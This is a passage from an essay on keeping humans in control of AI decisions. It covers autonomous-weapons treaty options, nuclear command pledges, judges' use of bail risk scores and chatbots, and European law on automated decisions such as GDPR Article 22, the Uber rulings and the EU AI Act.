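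The second way is to negotiate outside the CCW. In 1996 its parties could agree only on modest new limits on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa, and they concluded a complete ban on anti-personnel mines the following year. A similar group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008. The US stayed out of both treaties, but the other six G7 members joined both, which shows that they can accept a weapons ban without their main ally.

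A treaty made without the states that least want it would be faster to negotiate, and its text would not have to satisfy them. It can also affect countries that do not join, for example if banks and component makers in member states stop doing business with manufacturers of a banned weapon.

Singapore argued against this in Geneva, saying that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities in autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, also warned against moving them outside the CCW. The mine ban gives them some support. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from it because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. They might have been even less willing to give up a weapon that Russia was developing.

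A treaty outside the CCW would probably do the most good if it covered weapons its members can do without. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons meets that condition better than strict limits on anti-tank drones, which a country next to Russia may consider essential.

### Existing law and national policy

The third route needs no new treaty. Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions. It also applies to weapons invented after states wrote it, and it places its duties on people, who can't transfer them to a machine. National policy can then add detail suited to each army's weapons, and a defence ministry can revise that policy faster than 128 states can amend a protocol.

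This route also avoids banning a weapon that might save civilians. If a future munition can recognise a school bus better than a tired pilot can, a state that has renounced it will have to rely on the pilot. Russia argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages of this kind. Its conduct in Ukraine undermines its credibility on this subject but doesn't make the argument wrong.

Existing law doesn't specify how much human control an attack needs. Even Russia said in Geneva that human control is important for complying with the law, but it left the "forms and methods" of that control to each state. One army could conclude that a person must approve every target, another that a person need only mark an area on a map and activate the weapon, and both could claim to obey the same law. National policy doesn't settle the disagreement because governments can change their own policies, as the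 US is doing with Directive 3000.09.

Existing law should ease fears of a legal vacuum, but it is a weaker reason to reject a protocol, because a protocol could add the detail that the law lacks. States have done this before under the CCW. In 1995 they adopted a specific rule against blinding lasers, although a general ban on causing unnecessary suffering had long existed.

### The Political Declaration and REAIM

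While the CCW talks continued, governments made voluntary commitments on military AI, including decision-support software that the CCW's definition leaves out. The G7 leaders welcomed the two main commitments at Apulia.

The US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than fifty states endorsed it over the following year, including all seven G7 members. Under the declaration, states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to recognise automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the declaration doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

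REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Governments, companies and academics attend, and each summit produces a new text for states to endorse.

| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

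The decline may partly reflect the texts becoming more specific, since the first was a general call to action and the later ones covered principles and practice. But the loss of the two largest military powers matters more than the total. It also shows a weakness in REAIM's method, which lets a government leave by declining the next text, without withdrawing from anything or giving a reason. The Political Declaration has one fixed text, so an endorsement stays on the record, although a government can ignore it without legal consequences.

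Neither process includes inspections or a body that hears complaints. They are useful in practice mainly because officials can meet and compare how they test a targeting program or train its operators. In September 2026 the US proposed similar voluntary exchanges as part of the CCW's work. These could help careful armies improve but would put little pressure on armies that are careless.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

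Governments' clearest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the US, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only the decision itself, while the 2022 pledge also covers the information that leads to it.

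In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further, demanding by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The US, Britain and France were the only G7 members to vote against the resolution. Russia also voted against it. A nuclear power could vote this way and still want a president to make the launch decision, so the votes may be less inconsistent with the three countries' pledge than they look. It could object that the resolution covers entire systems, including communications software that may have no part in a launch decision, or that it presents human control as a temporary measure until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

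A promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision alone would miss the most dangerous errors, which are in the warnings that inform it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. If one AI system had combined the satellite and radar data into a single warning, Petrov would have had much less information with which to judge it.

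No treaty provides for checking these pledges, and nuclear powers keep their command systems among their closest secrets. Some partial checks are conceivable, though.

| Claim | Possible check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A launch needs physical action by two officers | Demonstrate the procedure to foreign inspectors, with secret parts covered | A second launch route that the inspectors never see |
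| People compare independent sources before reporting an attack | Exchange accounts of past false alarms and how staff detected them | Later changes to the software |
| No system retaliates automatically if the leaders are dead | Publish a declaration, which rivals compare with their own intelligence | A system that is switched off in peacetime |

The first check is the most feasible because it tests equipment and a procedure without revealing any code. It would also provide the least information, since Petrov's problem arose long before anyone reached a launch key. Governments could begin the second check with alarms that are decades old and no longer sensitive.

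Few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war on their behalf, which gives them their own reason to keep this pledge. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. It may see automatic retaliation as a deterrent, and would then have a reason to announce the system so that rivals know about it. Rivals could reduce this temptation by making such an attack less likely to succeed, for example by accepting limits on the missiles they could use for it.

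## Human control when courts use risk scores and AI

Human control should be easier for judges than for officers who control weapons, because judges usually have more time and can hear from the person the decision affects. Researchers have also studied it more closely in courts, mainly in the United States, where judges have used risk scores for many years.

### From arrest to detention

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use soon after an arrest. A judge then either releases the defendant on a promise to return or demands cash bail, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. The process has six stages:

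1. Court staff or their software collect nine facts: the defendant's age and eight details of his criminal history. Race and gender are not among them, but a criminal record depends partly on where the police patrol.
2. A formula awards points for these facts. According to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the developers derived the points from 750,000 past cases.
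3. The points produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing a court date, another for being arrested again, and a warning flag for violence.
4. Cut-off points chosen locally turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail.
5. The judge sees the nine facts, the scores and the recommendation, and decides.
6. The defendant can ask a court to change the order, but he may be in jail while he waits.

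Moving a cut-off changes the recommendation without changing anyone's risk. Suppose a county has 1,000 defendants with the following invented scores.

| Score | Defendants | Estimated risk of a new arrest if released | Expected arrests if all are released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 2 | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| 3 | 200 | 16% | 32 |
| 4 | 150 | 24% | 36 |
| 5 | 120 | 33% | 40 |
| 6 | 80 | 45% | 36 |

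The county at first recommends detention for scores of 5 and 6, then extends the recommendation to scores of 4. A defendant with a score of 4 has a 24% risk of arrest before and after the change, but the recommendation on the judge's printout changes from release to detention. If judges follow the new recommendation, they will detain 150 more people and prevent about 36 arrests. The other 114 or so would not have been arrested.

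The officials who moved the cut-off have therefore decided that preventing one arrest justifies jailing about three people who would not have been arrested. A judge who sees only the word "detain" may not realise that anyone made this choice.

The score also doesn't predict whether bail would help. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that defendants with the same risk can respond differently to bail. It may prevent one man's next crime, make no difference to a second man, and make a third more likely to offend, for example because he loses his job while in jail. A judge who treats a high score as a reason for bail is assuming that bail would make the defendant less likely to offend.

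### The Loomis case

The best-known American judgment on risk scores concerns Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

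The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the score. He imposed a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued on appeal that he couldn't check the COMPAS formula because the company that made it treated it as a trade secret, that the score described a group of similar people rather than him, and that it took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices responded to the secrecy argument by noting that his report listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as past arrests, which he could have corrected. The chance to correct answers helps a defendant whose record contains a mistake, but not one who thinks the formula gives too much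 weight to an accurate fact.

The justices allowed judges to consider COMPAS for some purposes but not others.

| A judge may consider the score when | A judge may not use the score |
|---|---|
| Diverting a low-risk offender from prison | To decide whether an offender goes to prison |
| Assessing whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community | As the deciding factor in that assessment |
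| Setting conditions of probation or supervision | To decide how severe the sentence is |

The first row is very hard for a judge to follow, because diverting someone from prison is itself a decision about whether he goes to prison. The judge has to count a low score in an offender's favour without counting a high one against him, although both affect who is imprisoned.

Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score has to contain five warnings:

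- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet checked the tool's accuracy for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant updating.
- The developers designed COMPAS for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

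A comment in the Harvard Law Review (2017) argued that such warnings would not make judges properly sceptical, because the warnings don't indicate how strong the criticisms are, most judges can't evaluate the tool themselves, and judges are under pressure to use it. A judge who has read the warning about minorities still doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7 or a 5.

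Loomis's case supports the critics. The trial judge knew some of the limits from the report, but he had not seen the five warnings. He later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The justices accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge may have been right, but people often misjudge what influenced them, and nobody asked a second judge to sentence Loomis without the score.

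Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction is sensible, but an outsider can hardly ever check whether a judge has followed it. Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine. She also complained that her colleagues didn't understand COMPAS and had refused a brief from its maker when "the court needed all the help it could get."

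### Do judges follow the scores?

Much of the early enthusiasm for risk scores came from simulations. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that it could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Because the model made these decisions alone, the simulation didn't show what happens when a judge sees a prediction and can ignore it.

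From June 2011, judges in Kentucky received a recommendation not to set cash bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Bail decisions changed markedly at first, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly, and judges drifted back towards their old habits within a few years. Missed court dates and new arrests did not fall.

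Albright used the same reform to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk estimate. The state calculated risk the same way before and after June 2011, and judges had already been using the estimate in about 80% of cases. But decisions not to set cash bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the estimate, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in these decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation itself.

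Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. The score gave judges no new information about them, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, probably because judges worry less about being blamed for a release if they can point to a recommendation. So changing the cut-off in the invented county above would probably change who goes to jail, even if every judge understood that nobody's risk had changed.

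Stevenson's and Albright's results are compatible. Albright measured bail decisions up to 2013, while Stevenson covered a longer period and also tracked what happened to defendants. Some people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

The benefits in Kentucky were also unequal. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges there ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial differences in release grew. Green cites evidence that judges in several other American jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release.

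Judges can also help defendants by departing from a score. Virginia introduced risk scores for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences so that judges could keep the least dangerous out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell overall. One reason is that young offenders got high scores, because youth predicts reoffending, but judges often treated them leniently anyway.

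Those judges were not necessarily making mistakes. Many people think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same theft, even if the younger person is more likely to steal again. A study that counts only reoffending would record this leniency as an error. However, racial differences in sentencing grew in the courts that seemed to use the score most, so the judges' discretion did not protect everyone.

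### Two randomised trials

The studies of Kentucky and Virginia compare periods, courts or groups of defendants, which may differ in other ways. A randomised trial avoids most of that problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first to test how risk scores affect judges in a real court. The trial lasted 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that this made it essentially random whether the judge received the PSA.

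Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from Dane County in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Imai and colleagues have since reported on a larger trial in four Utah counties. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published results. "Bail" includes a small number of Utah defendants whom judges detained without the option of paying.

| | Dane County | Utah |
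|---|---|---|
| First-arrest cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| PSA did not recommend release without bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judges set bail without seeing the PSA | 25% | 82% |
| Judges set bail after seeing the PSA | 26% | 76% |
| Decisions matched the PSA when judges hadn't seen it | 70% | 42% |
| Decisions matched the PSA when judges had seen it | 76% | 48% |

In both places, seeing the PSA raised agreement with it by about six percentage points, but judges did not simply follow it. Utah judges who saw a recommendation to release someone without bail still set bail in about seven cases out of ten.

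The PSA recommended bail about equally often in Dane County and Utah. Its recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions in Dane County and far more lenient than those in Utah. Whether a risk tool makes a court stricter or more lenient can therefore depend more on the court than on the tool, which is a good reason to test a tool locally before adopting it.

Different procedures may explain part of the gap. In Dane County the judge held a hearing, where defence lawyers could sometimes describe the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. Utah judges worked from a file, with no hearing and no statement from the defendant or his lawyer. Besides the charges and any criminal records they looked up, the judges relied mainly on a police officer's account of the arrest, usually a paragraph or two long. They therefore had little information that could reveal a wrong score.

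Seeing the PSA didn't improve judges' decisions in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if a judge set bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who then missed court or was arrested. The error rate was about the same with and without the PSA. There was also no good evidence that judges got better at recognising which recommendations to reject.

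Following the PSA automatically would probably have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed unnecessary bail on more people. Judges made every decision in the trial, so the researchers could estimate only a range for this comparison. They describe their results, which are based on about 40% of the trial's cases, as an illustration of their method.

In Utah, whether seeing the PSA improved judges' decisions depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against crime. Seeing it made judges more lenient, so it looks better to someone who thinks unnecessary bail does serious harm. Imai and colleagues calculated the result for many weightings, and no single answer held for all of them. Before claiming that its tool "works", a county would have to say publicly how much unnecessary detention it will accept.

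### When judges override

Averages like these can hide large differences between judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Matching the release rates separates skill from severity, since a judge can't look better just by detaining more people.

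Nobody knows how the defendants in jail would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers used the outcomes under lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have done.

The judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which decisions to override.

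The better judges were no more experienced than the others, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on facts like an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk people after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

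These results don't contradict the Dane County trial, where the judge did at least as well as the tool, because the two studies made the comparison differently. The PSA did worse in Dane County largely because its cut-offs led it to recommend bail more often than the judge wanted. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by fixing the release rate. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still give poor advice if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

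A court could let only its best judges override risk scores. But it would need years of data to identify them, and defendants would reasonably ask why their chance of an exception depended on which judge they got. Training all judges to ask about mental health and money seems fairer, although nobody has shown that it would make average judges as good as the best ones.

Public pressure doesn't seem to make overrides more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

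Judges don't necessarily use everything they see, though supporters of human judgment often say that a judge sees the whole person. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study in which Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton accurately modelled British bail decisions with simple rules based on a few facts. A judge who always applies the same three facts hardly gives defendants the individual consideration that the dignity argument calls for. Unlike a formula, though, she can change her approach when a defendant tells her something unusual.

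### Generative AI in the judge's office

A risk score gives the judge a number to consider alongside the case file. A chatbot can summarise the file, find precedents and draft the judgment, so it can influence much more of the decision.

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers noticed serious errors, including quotations or facts that didn't exist. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had decided a shareholders' lawsuit, and Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. That October the judges told the US Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

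AI errors can also reach a judge through the parties. In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order that a party's lawyer had drafted, and the order relied on cases that did not exist. The state's appeals court cancelled the order in June 2025. Judges in many American courts ask the winning side to draft an order, so a rule that covers only the court's own software would not apply to the AI tools lawyers use to draft these orders.

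Court cases invented by AI are among its easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look up a citation. An AI summary that leaves out an important sentence from a witness statement is more dangerous, because the judge won't notice the omission unless she reads the full statement, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

A British tax judge, Christopher McNall, showed how a court can limit this danger. In a September 2025 decision he disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents. He said he had checked the summaries and had not used AI for legal research. The dispute was about whether one side had to hand over documents, and he didn't have to decide whether any witness was telling the truth. His disclosure let both sides look for mistakes the software might have caused. But he disclosed this voluntarily, and an appeal court would still have to rely on his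 statement that he had checked the summaries.

To test whether a model could decide cases itself, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an AI model from 2024, the same facts about Dane County defendants that the PSA uses. Llama 3 set unnecessary bail more often than the human judge. This is weak evidence about current models, and Llama 3 did not see the police officer's account or anything the defence lawyer said.

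Newer models do well in some legal tests. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and which outcome the precedent supported. The model followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges had tended to do the opposite. In a 2026 follow-up about which state's law applied to a car accident, GPT-5 reached the legally expected result every time, while judges did so about half the time.

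These results could support either replacing judges or keeping them. People who want like cases decided alike will prefer the model, but people who think a good judge sometimes bends a rule to avoid an injustice will not. In the war crimes case, though, sympathy was legally irrelevant and looks more like bias than wisdom. Both experiments also gave participants settled facts, so neither tested deciding whom to believe, which is much of a trial judge's work.

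### Italy's Law 132 and Britain's guidance

Italy passed its AI law, Law 132, in September 2025, fifteen months after hosting the G7 summit that produced the statement on judges. Article 15 reserves to magistrates all decisions on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders and judgments.

This is clearer than the G7's wording because it names the tasks that a person must do instead of forbidding "interference". It is also binding. It covers facts and evidence, where an AI summary could do most harm. In Italy, "magistrates" include prosecutors as well as judges. Article 14 adds a similar rule for public administration, which should cover prison staff. Officials may use AI only as support, and the person who decides remains solely responsible.

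But Article 15 does not specify how a magistrate must reach her own decision. If a judge asks a chatbot to weigh the evidence, reads its draft for two minutes and signs it, she has formally adopted the judgment and may sincerely say that she agreed with it. The article requires no record of what the software produced and sets no penalty for relying on it. Italian courts can still rely on an older constitutional rule that judges must give reasons for their decisions. A higher court can overturn a ruling whose reasons are missing or contradictory, but it can't easily detect that a machine wrote the reasons if they are good.

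Article 14 also risks protecting the managers who bought the program at the expense of the official who uses it. Making her solely responsible gives her a motive to check the output, but if her office also gives her hundreds of files a week, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors she had no time to catch.

The justice ministry authorises AI tools for the ordinary courts until the EU's AI Act fully applies. This keeps judges from uploading confidential files to any chatbot they like. It also lets the government choose the software that summarises cases, including cases against the government. A committee of judges could reduce that danger by testing the tools and publishing the results.

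The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance for judges on using AI in December 2023 and revised it in October 2025. The guidance describes AI as potentially useful for summarising documents and for administrative work, but advises against using chatbots for legal analysis or for legal research that the judge can't check independently. Judges remain personally responsible for everything they issue in their own name.

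This gives judges much more practical direction for their everyday work than the Italian statute does, but it is only guidance. Judges also don't generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so a defendant in London might never learn that AI had summarised his evidence. An Italian defendant has a better rule to cite but would find it just as hard to learn whether the judge broke it.

### Proving that a judge merely followed the machine

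In Wisconsin, a defendant who says the judge relied on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Loomis lost even though he had a transcript in which the judge mentioned the score. Other defendants may have even less evidence, and the table lists what they could look for.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The judge repeated the score and mentioned nothing specific to the defendant | A judge, or her software, can write better reasons after the decision |
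| A copied error | The ruling contains a false fact or an invented case from the AI's draft | It works only if the draft contained an error |
| Software logs | The judge opened the score but not the evidence, or signed within seconds | She may have read the evidence on paper, and the court may keep the logs secret |
| A pattern across cases | Her decisions change abruptly at the cut-off | It doesn't prove what happened in this case |

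A copied error is the strongest evidence of these because it is hard to explain any other way. The withdrawn American rulings came to light this way. But as the software improves, this evidence will become rarer, even if judges rely on the software more.

Patterns across many cases can be persuasive. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants just below the cut-off and 40% of those just above it, although their estimated risks are almost the same. The recommendation probably changes the outcome for about 30 in every 100 defendants near the line, but nobody can tell which 30. American courts are reluctant to accept this kind of proof in an individual case. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a Black man's death sentence despite statistics suggesting that race influenced such sentences in Georgia, because the statistics didn't prove discrimination in his own case.

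The defendant usually can't question the judge either, even though the judge knows most about how the software was used. Courts rightly protect deliberations so that judges can change their minds and speak freely with colleagues without fearing that a losing party will interrogate them.

It may be easier to challenge the tool than the judge. Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner in Canada, argued that nobody had shown that the prison service's risk tools were accurate for Indigenous people. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in his favour. The law required the service to take reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, but it had kept using the tools despite long-standing concerns. Ewert did not have to prove that any official had blindly followed a score. In Loomis's case, the lack of a study of the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin led only to a warning.

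Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but not his release. A challenge like his would fail if the tool were accurate, even if a judge followed it without thinking.

In that situation, the law could shift the burden of proof. The hypothetical rule on early release already requires the judge to note a provisional view before she opens the score, and a similar rule could cover AI drafts. If the note were missing, an appeal court would presume that she had followed the machine, and the defendant would no longer have to prove it.

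Judges could object that writing the note exposes their deliberations and takes time they don't have. The court could keep the note sealed unless the defendant appeals, and a few sentences would be enough in most cases. A judge could also write a careless note just to satisfy the rule, but an appeal court could compare it with the evidence and the final reasons, which the judges who heard Loomis's appeal could not do.

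## Legal duties of human oversight in civilian life

In 2023 drivers won a case against Uber in Amsterdam under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Uber lost because it couldn't show that the employees who checked its software's fraud alerts had made any real difference. The drivers didn't have to prove what those employees had been thinking, whereas most defendants who suspect that a judge merely followed a score fail because they can't prove what the judge was thinking.

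### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) divides this into three conditions in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023): there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effect must be legal or similarly significant. A website's automatic refusal of a loan meets all three conditions, but a film recommendation fails the third.

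The CJEU treats the right in Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break the law even if nobody complains. An automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 thus requires a human in the decision by default, but accepts a right of appeal to a human when an exception applies.

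Violations can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also claim compensation.

The GDPR doesn't apply when police or prisons process personal data to investigate crimes or carry out sentences. A 2016 EU directive covers that processing, and its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that harm someone unless a law allows them and provides at least a right to human intervention. The main rule for a Catalan parole score is therefore the Spanish law that implements this directive. The CJEU's judgments on Article 22 of the GDPR would probably influence how a court reads that law, since the wording is so similar.

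### When a score is the decision

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers chose whether to lend.

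If the CJEU had accepted that SCHUFA made no decision, the woman who was refused a loan would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of her score. The bank would have had to explain its decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain. The CJEU therefore ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, banks refused a consumer's loan application almost every time the score was low.

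The judges did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. They took the description of the banks' practice from the German court that had referred the case, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A score that settles 99% of applications is surely a decision, but it is unclear whether one that settles 70% is.

A high rate of agreement between the score and the final decision does not by itself show that the score determined the decision, because officials such as RisCanvi's validators might often have reached the same conclusion without it. To use the SCHUFA argument, a prisoner would need to know what happens when the score conflicts with the rest of the file.

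### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had rated them a poor risk. The agency didn't adequately explain the assessment. The CJEU's press release on the resulting judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the explanation the customer should have received.

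An explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, since few people could make sense of it. It may help to tell applicants how different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could write, "You would have got the contract if you had not missed two payments in 2023." Someone who never missed those payments would then know what to dispute.

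A company can't withhold the explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Eric Loomis, whose American judges never saw the formula behind his score, would have been better off under this rule. But the GDPR guarantees the explanation only for solely automated decisions, so a company that adds a human reviewer can avoid both the duty to explain and the prohibition on such decisions, unless someone shows that the reviewer contributed nothing meaningful to the decision.

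### Uber's reviewers

Four Uber drivers tried to show this after the company closed their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber's software had flagged them, and the company said a specialised team had then investigated each case. According to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The first court accepted this description as evidence of meaningful human involvement.

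The appeal court, however, found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court (2023) reports. A London barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer wrote that report. WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains that Uber's investigators worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with the drivers. The court had no examples or figures of cases in which the investigators decided whether to close an account based on a conversation with the blocked driver.

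According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, one of the four drivers lost because Uber had interviewed him or her before closing the account. The judges considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An interview alone doesn't show that these conditions were met, because the interviewer may have lacked that authority. It does at least give the driver a chance to mention information the software doesn't have.

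The ruling helps other claimants mainly because it required Uber to explain what its reviewers did. Employers that expect the same question have a reason to record how often their reviewers reject an alert and why. But the drivers did not get their information immediately. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply, as the drivers' union, ADCU, announced in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

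The Dutch data protection authority acted on a much larger scale in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. This case was simpler in one respect, because the authority found no human involvement in the decisions. They included temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case.

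Uber disputes the finding on permanent closures and considers the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters, published by CNA). That number leaves out fraud suspensions and the other years between 2018 and 2022, so it doesn't show how many people the software affected. Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines also remain unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

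### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 22 concerns whether a human took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates whether the software lets that person oversee it effectively. It divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

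- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk. They must keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. They must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

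These articles don't require a person to approve each decision. A deployer could let a high-risk system act by itself while an employee watches, as long as she can intervene effectively and no other law requires more. The articles do require her to have competence and authority, and a generous reading of "support" would include enough time. But a reviewer also needs a source of information other than the system and protection from a manager who dislikes overrides, and neither article guarantees these.

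The second item on the list, awareness of automation bias, is the least convincing. Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily stop it, even if the provider puts a warning on every screen. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. But an inspector could argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a parole program if they miss nine out of ten planted errors, though a provider would reply that the deployer trained them badly.

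### Two people for a face match

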